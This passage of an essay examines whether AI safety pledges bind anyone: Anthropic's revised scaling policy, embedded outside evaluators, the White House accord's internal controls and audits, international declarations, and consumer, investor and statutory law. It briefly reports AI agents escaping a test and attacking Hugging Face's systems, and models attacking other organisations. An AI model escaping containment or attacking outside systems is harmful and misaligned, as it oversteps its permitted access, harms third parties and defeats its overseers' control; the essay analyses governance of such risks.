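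By Hobbes's test, the rivals' behaviour would be a poor excuse for breaking a promise, because Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors who might not pause. A version of the policy from October 2024 provided for this. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another company passed the same threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the United States government to act. Anthropic could have kept the general commitment and relied on that exception when the situation arose.

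However, Anthropic can point to a change in circumstances since 2023, when it was reasonable to hope that other companies would adopt similar limits and that the government would then make them compulsory. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* describes how the Trump administration instead cancelled a requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government, and tried to block state regulation. A company that promised to go first, expecting others to follow, has some reason to reconsider when they don't. But this reason would be stronger if Anthropic had stated that expectation as a condition of its pledge.

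The argument that pausing alone would achieve nothing is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model can already help people make a weapon, withholding a second such model may protect few people. But if the danger is that Anthropic's own model might break out of the company's systems, Anthropic could prevent that by not building the model, whatever its rivals release.

A company that pauses only when it is well ahead does so when it has the least to lose. A pause is also most likely to help then, since nobody else is about to release a comparable model. But several companies may be close together. If all of them adopted the same condition, none would have to pause, even if each considered the model it was developing too dangerous. They could solve this only by agreeing to pause together or by having a government require it.

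METR's policy director called Anthropic's revision of its policy "more evidence that society is not prepared" for the catastrophic risks AI could bring. The director also worried about the loss of what METR calls binary thresholds, which a model either crosses or does not. Without them, each model might be only slightly riskier than the last, so that nobody ever sees a clear reason to stop. This criticism could be right even if Anthropic broke no promise, because a change it was entitled to make could still have made the public less safe.

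### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the development of new models until safeguards could catch up. He also called for permanent outside evaluators at AI companies, and Anthropic committed to having them without waiting for other companies. Nautilus reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied on X that he agreed and that OpenAI would have embedded evaluators too.

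This exchange looks a little like Bob asking Lily to dance, except that Anthropic had not made its commitment depend on a reply. Anthropic would therefore still have to keep its word if OpenAI did not. The companies also probably do not need each other's permission to withdraw, as they would if they had made a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense.

Anthropic soon began to carry out its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged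 information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing what was redacted.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions. A company could therefore truthfully say it has several outside evaluators while controlling what some of them publish.

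Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, but an evaluator that hopes for further work may still hesitate to publish harsh findings. These arrangements improve on the White House commitments of 2023, which gave nobody the task of checking whether companies kept them, but the extent of the improvement depends on whether METR can publish findings that Anthropic does not want published.

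### The "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The 308-word document is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
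2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects to the signatories' wording that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The article's author used to negotiate agreements with companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for national security risks, and argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should". In the author's view, the companies made a firmer commitment only where they wrote that they "will meet regularly" to develop standards.

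Someone who says "I believe people should give blood" has expressed an opinion, but has not promised to give any. The signatories went further. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes them as also writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has since written that the leaders "have committed to implementing" the controls and audits, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and Anthropic refers to what the companies "pledged". It would be hard for either company to argue later that it had only been stating a belief.

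Many critics focused on the lack of enforcement. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, and that safety advocates do not consider "morally binding" the same as enforceable. They are right, but the lack of a penalty affects whether companies will keep the accord more than whether they ought to.

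The accord's vagueness is a more serious objection to calling it binding. Nautilus reports that Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI governance, pointed out that the accord does not define "robust internal controls" or propose any way to measure them. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that it lets companies define safety on their own terms. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it does not set qualifications for auditors, specify what they must test or require anyone to publish the results. A company could hire an inexperienced auditor, ignore most of the auditor's advice and still claim to have done everything it pledged.

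The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* takes the opposite view and calls the companies' responsibilities "explicit and clear". It also regards the freedom to choose an auditor as an advantage, because government licensing could be slow and rigid. Both sides are partly right, because some layers are more definite than others. Anyone can check whether a company has an outside auditor or a board committee, but judging whether its controls are "robust" requires first deciding how good they need to be.

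In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The accord's wording about hacking could commit OpenAI either to making sure that this never happens again or only to having controls that aim to prevent it, and nobody has the authority to decide which. Another such attack would be a breach on the first reading, however careful OpenAI had been, but might not be on the second.

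Agreements negotiated by the Committee on Foreign Investment must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and Homeland Security Newswire applies the same test to the accord. A promise can bind without passing this test, but people can reasonably use the test to decide how far to rely on a promise. The accord does poorly on all four requirements. It does not change the companies' commercial reasons for building more powerful models, so it may not be effective. Without published audits, outsiders cannot verify or monitor much. The accord sets no penalties. However, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, interviewed in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), thinks the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public commitment as a deceptive business practice.

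In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball observes that Trump left that commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and reports that Zuckerberg called the accord a start rather than the only thing the companies would ever do. The people who wrote the 2023 commitments had also hoped for more. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) reports that one of them, Ben Buchanan, told him they had known voluntary pledges would not be enough. Sanger thinks the new accord goes further in one respect, because the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm. But the accord itself requires only that they "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, so the stronger duty seems to come from the separate pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI.

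If the accord is a promise, the companies made it to one another, and each can reasonably demand that the others keep it. They also wrote that the controls would give their customers and the public confidence in the technology, which suggests that they wanted the public to rely on what they said. Trump's signature might mean that he accepted the promise on the public's behalf. But someone who can accept a promise for others may also be able to waive it for them, and a president who opposes regulation might readily do so. The public's claim would then depend on whether he still cared that the companies kept their word.

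The accord has become more definite since September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration met the six companies on 3 December 2026 and announced deadlines. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They were also to announce by then how they would put their internal controls in place, and they committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Anyone will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor on time, which was not true of most of what the companies pledged in 2023.

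The White House used weaker language about the boards, saying that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review their compliance with the accord. A company that aims for that date and misses it has arguably kept its word. Even if every committee meets on time, each will judge its own company by standards the company wrote.

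## What do governments owe under declarations on frontier AI?

A government that distrusts companies' pledges can replace them with a law, but no higher body can do the same for commitments between governments. Since 2023, governments have issued at least seven joint texts on advanced AI, most of which contain few promises. A government that signs one may still take on obligations of justice, in the broad sense, to the other signatories, its own citizens or people abroad.

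### Seven texts in three years

In November 2023, governments meeting in England agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). At the next summit, in May 2024, leaders issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). A larger group of ministers added a statement the next day, reproduced in full in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 each produced a declaration.

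Norway and Finland then launched an appeal on 21 September 2026, the day before the general debate opened at the United Nations. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the wording and the 22 names. On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, a text for companies as well as governments. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces it.

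| Text | Who took part | Notable absences | Typical verbs | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Russia | "Affirm", "resolve", "encourage" | More summits and a research network |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | China, India | "Affirm", "support", "aim" | A planned network of safety institutes |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | "Recognize", "plan", "intend" | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
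| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | US, UK | "Recognize", "note" | More meetings and a platform for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and the UK | None of the leading AI powers | "Recognize", "take note" | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools |
| September call, 2026 | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | US, China, UK, France | "Call for" | None of its own |
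| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six or nine countries, and about ten companies | US, China, Germany | "Commit", "agree", "recognize" | A common evaluation framework, a public repository and alerts |

Governments seem more willing to join a text that requires little of them. Of the twenty countries that backed the September call, only five had signed the Paris Call when it came out, although both texts remained open to further signatories. Seven texts are too few to prove much, and some governments may not have had time to study the Paris Call.

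It isn't clear which countries signed the Paris Call. The Dutch government lists nine, but Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* list the same six, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, so the Dutch government may have counted some participants as signatories. In Hart's terms, the Paris Call lacks a good rule of recognition. Treaties rarely leave doubt about who has joined, because the parties usually appoint a depositary to keep the official record.

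The verb in a declaration affects what a government owes. In Seoul, the ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier AI would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The summit ended without agreed thresholds. Unlike the companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks by then, the ministers had only stated an intention. On Owens's account, they owed one another sincerity, and a warning if they dropped the plan, but they did not owe anyone the thresholds.

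The leaders who signed the September call promised even less. They asked companies to accept independent testing, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution to set standards and verify compliance. Norway's prime minister compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Calling for these measures is not a promise to carry them out, just as someone who calls for a lower speed limit has not promised to drive slowly. Other governments could still fairly call a signatory hypocritical if it hid its own AI incidents.

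### How to tell a treaty from a statement

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the parties call it. Whether a declaration is a treaty therefore depends on whether the governments intended to create legal rights and duties. If they did, they must keep the agreement in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), and they cannot use their own domestic law to excuse a breach.

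Judges look for an intention to be legally bound in the text and the circumstances, and give less weight to what a minister later claims to have meant. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never thought he was making a legally binding agreement. The International Court of Justice held in 1994 that the minutes were a treaty anyway, because they listed commitments that both governments had accepted. By contrast, when the Greek and Turkish prime ministers issued a joint communiqué in 1975 about taking a dispute to the same court, the judges found that it did not commit Turkey to letting Greece bring the case alone.

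Owens and Atiyah disagree about whether someone can make a promise without meaning to. The ruling on Bahrain is closer to Atiyah's view, since it holds governments to what they appeared to accept.

None of the seven declarations on AI looks like a treaty. They mostly express shared aims and lack the usual clauses on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the September call is not binding regulation and that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and testing rules. The Paris Call is further from a treaty in one respect, since companies signed it and the Vienna Convention covers only agreements between states. Governments could in principle use such a document to bind one another, but they would normally make that clear.

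### When one government's word is enough

A government can also bind itself legally without any agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The next year, the French president and his ministers said publicly that France would stop these tests after that summer's series. In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the International Court of Justice held that these statements had legally bound France. It did not matter to the Court that Australia and New Zealand had neither accepted the statements nor given anything in return. The Court found that France had publicly addressed the whole world, intending to bind itself, and that other countries were entitled to rely on its good faith. Since France now had a duty to stop, the Court saw nothing left to decide.

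Judge Federico de Castro dissented because he saw no sign that France had meant to take on a legal obligation rather than just announce a policy. His doubt is reasonable, since France had refused to take part in the case and it would be surprising if its president had chosen to give the Court a reason to hold France to his words.

The same court was stricter in 1986. Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept a commission's view of its border with Burkina Faso, even if the line ran through his own capital. The judges held that this did not bind Mali, because the two countries could easily have made a formal agreement and hadn't. France, by contrast, could hardly have signed a treaty with the whole world to reassure it. Governments that draft an AI declaration together are more like Mali, since they could have written a treaty instead.

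In 2006 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that advises the United Nations, drew up guiding principles from cases like these. A statement can legally bind a state if:

1. Someone with the authority to bind the state makes it, such as the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister;
2. The speaker makes it publicly and shows a will to bind the state;
3. Its terms are clear and specific, with any doubt resolved in favour of a narrow reading.

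Judges should also consider the circumstances of a declaration and how other governments reacted to it. A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on what the state said about revocation, how far others have relied on the declaration and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. Philosophers ask similar questions about ordinary promises.

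### One sentence of the Paris Call

The Paris Call states, in one of its firmest sentences, that policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for whistleblowers to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Suppose that Canada, which is on every list of signatories, never sets up such a channel.

Canada's prime minister has the authority to bind his country, he joined the declaration publicly, and "commit" is a strong verb. The content is also fairly specific, because a country that offers no channel has plainly not done what the sentence describes. But the sentence sets no deadline, and nothing in it suggests a legal duty. The companies also "commit" to things in the document, so the verb alone can't show that anyone meant to create obligations under international law. The Dutch government files the text under "diplomatic statement", and BetaKit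 found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. With this much doubt, the Commission's principles favour the narrow reading, on which Canada has probably made no legal commitment.

A government that signs a non-binding declaration may still have made a promise, because it can want to stay out of court without wanting to be free to ignore what it has said. One could object that governments choose a non-binding form to stay free, and that everyone present knows it, so the form is equivalent to adding "but I'm not promising". But "commit" would be an odd verb for a government that wanted to be free to ignore what it had said. Suppose a government commits to providing a channel for reporting dangers. If an employee of an AI company reports a danger because she believes the channel exists, and loses her job, she has a good complaint against the government that misled her.

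The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 shows how much people can do with a non-binding text. The Soviet Union and its allies accepted its passages on human rights, and dissidents in Moscow and Prague soon formed groups that publicly held their governments to them. The dissidents had no legal case under the Act, and many went to prison. But their governments could no longer easily dismiss the standards as foreign, because they had signed the Act.

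### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Early signatories included the European Union, Britain and the United States. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also make remedies available to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and report to a regular conference of the parties.

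The convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It was not in force at the end of 2025. Until it enters into force, a signatory has a weaker duty not to defeat the convention's purpose, and that duty ends if the signatory makes clear that it will not join.

The convention is legally stronger than the declarations but not always more demanding. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and gives them some choice about how to deal with private companies. A government could probably comply without testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities. In the Paris Call, governments and companies agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format. That is a more definite commitment on frontier AI than most of what the convention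 contains.

### Equal shares and the network of institutes

For Nagel, the declarations and the convention are agreements among independent parties, so they create no duties of socioeconomic justice. But some governments worry about inequality as well as danger. President Lee of South Korea warned the United Nations in September 2026 that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The ministers in Seoul had already recognised, in a statement Rwanda joined, that the benefits of AI "should be shared equitably". On Nagel's view, Rwanda has no complaint of socioeconomic justice if nearly all the gains go to the United States.

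However, a promise can be about almost anything, including equal shares. If the richer countries had promised Rwanda a fixed amount of computing power each year, they would owe Rwanda that power as a matter of justice in the broad sense, and Nagel could agree. But the ministers only recognised a principle, and Rwanda could not work out from it what anyone owed.

The declarations have also helped create a standing body. In a statement annexed to the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024), leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to build an international network on the science of AI safety. Government institutes that test AI models launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It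 is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the signatories of the Paris Call want it to help make test results comparable across countries.

The leaders based this cooperation on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". If Britain shares its test results for a new model and another member uses them while hiding its own, Britain can complain that it was treated unfairly as a fellow participant, even though the two governments signed no treaty.

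People outside the network might invoke Cohen and Sabel's duty of inclusion if the network's work came to affect them seriously. At present the network mainly develops and compares tests, and no company has to obey it. But suppose regulators in large markets begin to accept a model as safe once it passes the network's tests, and all the tests are in English. A model might refuse to explain in English how to make a poison, yet explain it in Swahili. People in Tanzania, which is not a member, would then be less safe because of how the network designed its tests, and could reasonably demand that it consider their language.

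The ministers in Seoul accepted that testing methods should take account of linguistic diversity, and in 2025 the network's members tested models in ten languages, including Swahili. The leaders went further in one way, declaring that they "will actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about governing AI. This is close to a promise of inclusion, but it covers only conversations, so a government could invite Tanzanian experts to every conference and still ignore them whenever it chose a test. Cohen and Sabel would ask whether Tanzanians' interests had affected the choice.

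### People whose governments did not sign

A declaration cannot impose duties on countries that stayed out of it. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, and his government does not owe anyone the institution that the September signatories want. His refusal did not clearly break an earlier commitment either. At Bletchley, the United States resolved to keep cooperating on the risks of frontier AI and to act "as appropriate". That wording leaves a later president free to reject a particular institution, but refusing to cooperate at all would fit badly with the commitment.

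Suppose that company A is based in a country whose government signed the Bletchley Declaration, and that some of the residents live across the border, in a country that signed nothing. Governments had duties to their neighbours before the declaration. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships hit mines in its waters. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

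Lawyers disagree about how far such duties extend to software, and some governments deny that international law requires them to stop harmful cyber operations from their territory. If the duties do extend to AI, a declaration could be important evidence of what a government knew. A government that recognised at Bletchley the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" can hardly claim later that it did not know its companies might endanger people abroad. The signatories of the Paris Call also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

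A government can often act on such knowledge without waiting for a global agreement. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights organisation, criticised the September call because negotiating an agreement would take years, while the European Union and the United States could already hold companies to account under existing laws, including those against hacking, cash.ch reports in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. If he is right about those laws, a government that lets company A endanger people across the border cannot use the continuing talks as an excuse. A government that signed nothing has no better excuse, although the residents might find it harder to prove what it knew.

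## How can a pledge become binding, and is anyone obliged to make it so?

A company can be taken to court over a pledge even if it never meant to create a legal duty. The law already forbids companies to mislead customers, break contracts or deceive investors, and a broken pledge can support a case on any of these grounds. But such laws mostly protect people who deal with the company, so they do little for the residents, who may never buy anything from company A. Legislators can protect the residents more directly by turning companies' pledges into statutory duties.

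### Misleading customers

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices about a product. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. If A tells its customers that it tests every model against the limit in its pledge, and then skips the tests, the FTC could have a strong case. The ban on unfair practices covers conduct likely to cause consumers substantial injury, if they can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it, regardless of what the company has said.

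Deception is harder to prove if the company was honest when it made the pledge and changed its policy later. In 2004 the FTC brought a similar case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out its customers' personal details. Gateway later rewrote its privacy policy, and the FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new version to details the company had already collected. By the same reasoning, A could probably loosen its pledge for future models if it told its customers, but its legal position would be weaker if it quietly lowered the protections on a service they had already paid for.

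Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so B, C and the residents can complain to it but can't make it act. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach, so it obtains an order, and the company risks large fines if it violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

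On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency subpoenaed both companies two weeks later. The subpoenas sought marketing materials and records of safety incidents, and the inquiry also covers misleading claims about product safety, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC has also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and the inquiry extends to METR. But by 4 November the agency had announced no legal action against OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Directivos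 de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

State governments have gone further, using their own consumer protection laws. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, seeking civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that the states allege, among other things, that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. They still have to prove this. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* adds that Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards. If Arkansas succeeded, a court would be imposing something like a pledge to pause, but on only one company.

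Laws against deception can also discourage pledges, because a company reduces its legal risk by saying less. Company A might have to defend every sentence it has published about its tests, while the FTC couldn't accuse Company D of breaking a promise, because it made none.

### Contracts and reliance

A promise to the public can occasionally be a contract. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used its device as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill did, and in 1892 the English Court of Appeal made the company pay her. The judges held that the advertisement was an offer to the whole world, which she had accepted by using the device. The company could not dismiss the offer as sales talk, because it had also announced that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity.

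The residents could not rely on this case. English and American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if the other side gives something in return, and a safety pledge usually requires nothing from the public. B and C have a stronger claim because they gave A promises of their own, but they would still have to prove that all three companies meant the pledge to be legally binding and that its terms were definite enough for a judge to apply. The companies could also let the residents enforce the contract by writing it for their benefit, since American courts let outsiders enforce a contract if the parties intended to benefit them in particular.

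Competition law makes such an agreement risky. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court answered that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable. A, B and C might safely agree on how to test a model, since companies often share technical standards, but an agreement to withhold products from the market looks more like what the Act forbids, and they might need a statute to protect it.

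American courts can also enforce a promise for which nobody gave anything in return. The person suing must show that the promisor should have expected her to rely on the promise, that she did rely on it, and that refusing to enforce it would be unjust. A hospital that put off replacing its software because of A's pledge could try this argument, but it would first have to convince the court that the pledge was a promise. General Motors received tax breaks from Ypsilanti Township in Michigan after saying that it expected to keep people employed at its local plant. When it decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to stay. An appeals court reversed the order in 1993, holding that the company's statements of its hopes and expectations did not amount to a promise.

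### What investors can enforce

When a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a registration statement. People who buy the shares can sue if the statement contained an important falsehood or left out something needed to keep it from misleading them, and they don't have to prove that the company knew. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also act.

In a registration statement filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic defines its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit, but warns investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve this (L.A. Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). The filing also lists 93 pages of risks, including lawsuits over harm caused by Anthropic's models (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Such warnings make it hard for an investor to complain that Anthropic guaranteed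 safety, but they would not excuse a false statement about what the company was already doing, such as a claim that outside evaluators had access they did not have.

Even a successful case would compensate shareholders rather than residents. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010, shareholders sued, alleging that the company had misled them about its safety record, and won a $265 million settlement. That money was for investors' losses on their shares, and the miners' families had to bring their own claims.

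Anthropic has also taken on a legal duty to consider outsiders. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, its stated public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The residents could easily be among those people. But Delaware allows only stockholders to sue over the balance, so the residents have no legal claim against the directors who must consider them. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

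### Statutes that turn pledges into duties

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bases a legal duty on a company's own policy. It requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They may change the framework, but must publish any important change and their reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. Legislators in other states, including Illinois, have taken up similar measures.

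The European Union combines a voluntary code with a binding law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this, and companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Meta is therefore in company D's position with respect to the code, but it must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

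| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties on these models since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
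| Who can seek or impose penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their models attacked other organisations. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson said that it had so far only sent requests and begun assessing the answers. The AI Act exempts some research, so the companies could argue that the Act does not cover attacks during internal tests.

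A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks leaves them free to choose what goes in. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) lists the "Frontier Compliance Framework" it wrote for California beside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls that policy "our voluntary framework". California can fine Anthropic for failing to follow the compliance framework, but not for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, unless Anthropic misleads people about whether it is keeping that promise. A company can therefore keep its most demanding promises out of the document that the law enforces.

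The European code goes further, at least in its text. Its signatories commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, much as companies promised in Seoul. Signatories still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must explain those criteria to a regulator that can question them.

Each legal route supplies some of the features of law that a bare pledge lacks:

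| Feature | Consumer law | Contract or reliance | Investor law | Statute on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sanction | Orders, and sometimes fines | Usually compensation | Mainly compensation | Fines |
| Application to a company that pledged nothing | Only through the ban on unfair practices | No | Only to what it tells investors | Yes |
| Limits on withdrawal | Few, if the company tells its customers | Whatever the contract says | Few | Strong, though a company may be able to revise its own framework |
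| Lawsuits by the residents | Not under Section 5 | Only if the contract was for their benefit or they relied on the promise | Only if they hold shares | Not for fines under the California or New York law |

### Kant and Rawls on creating institutions

If a statute would protect the residents better than a pledge does, someone may have a duty to create it. One argument for such a duty comes from Kant's *Doctrine of Right* (1797). He argues that people who cannot avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature, in which nobody has public authority, and accept common laws. This applies even if they are all good-natured, because without common laws each is entitled to act on her own view of what is right. If two honest farmers disagree about the boundary between their fields, neither has to accept the other's judgement. Neither has to stay off the other's land either, because neither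 can be sure that the other will do the same.

The AI companies already operate under states, so they have left the state of nature in general. But where no law limits how dangerous a model may be, they are in much the same position as the farmers. A, B and C may sincerely want to protect everyone, yet they have no right to impose their limit on D, and D has no right to decide for the residents how much danger they must accept. Kant would say that only a law made on behalf of all of them can settle the matter. He also thought people may force one another to accept a system of common laws, so D could not object to a fair law merely because it had never agreed.

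Kant thought that states, too, ought to leave their lawless condition, but he feared that a single world government would become a despotism. He instead recommended a league that its member states could dissolve, and described it as a substitute for the world republic that reason seemed to demand. So although he argued that people must not leave justice to voluntary cooperation, he settled for a voluntary association between states.

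In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues for a similar duty on different grounds. His natural duty of justice requires people to comply with just institutions that apply to them, and to help establish just arrangements that do not exist yet, at least if they can do so without sacrificing too much. People have this duty whether or not they have signed anything, so it applies to D's directors as much as to A's.

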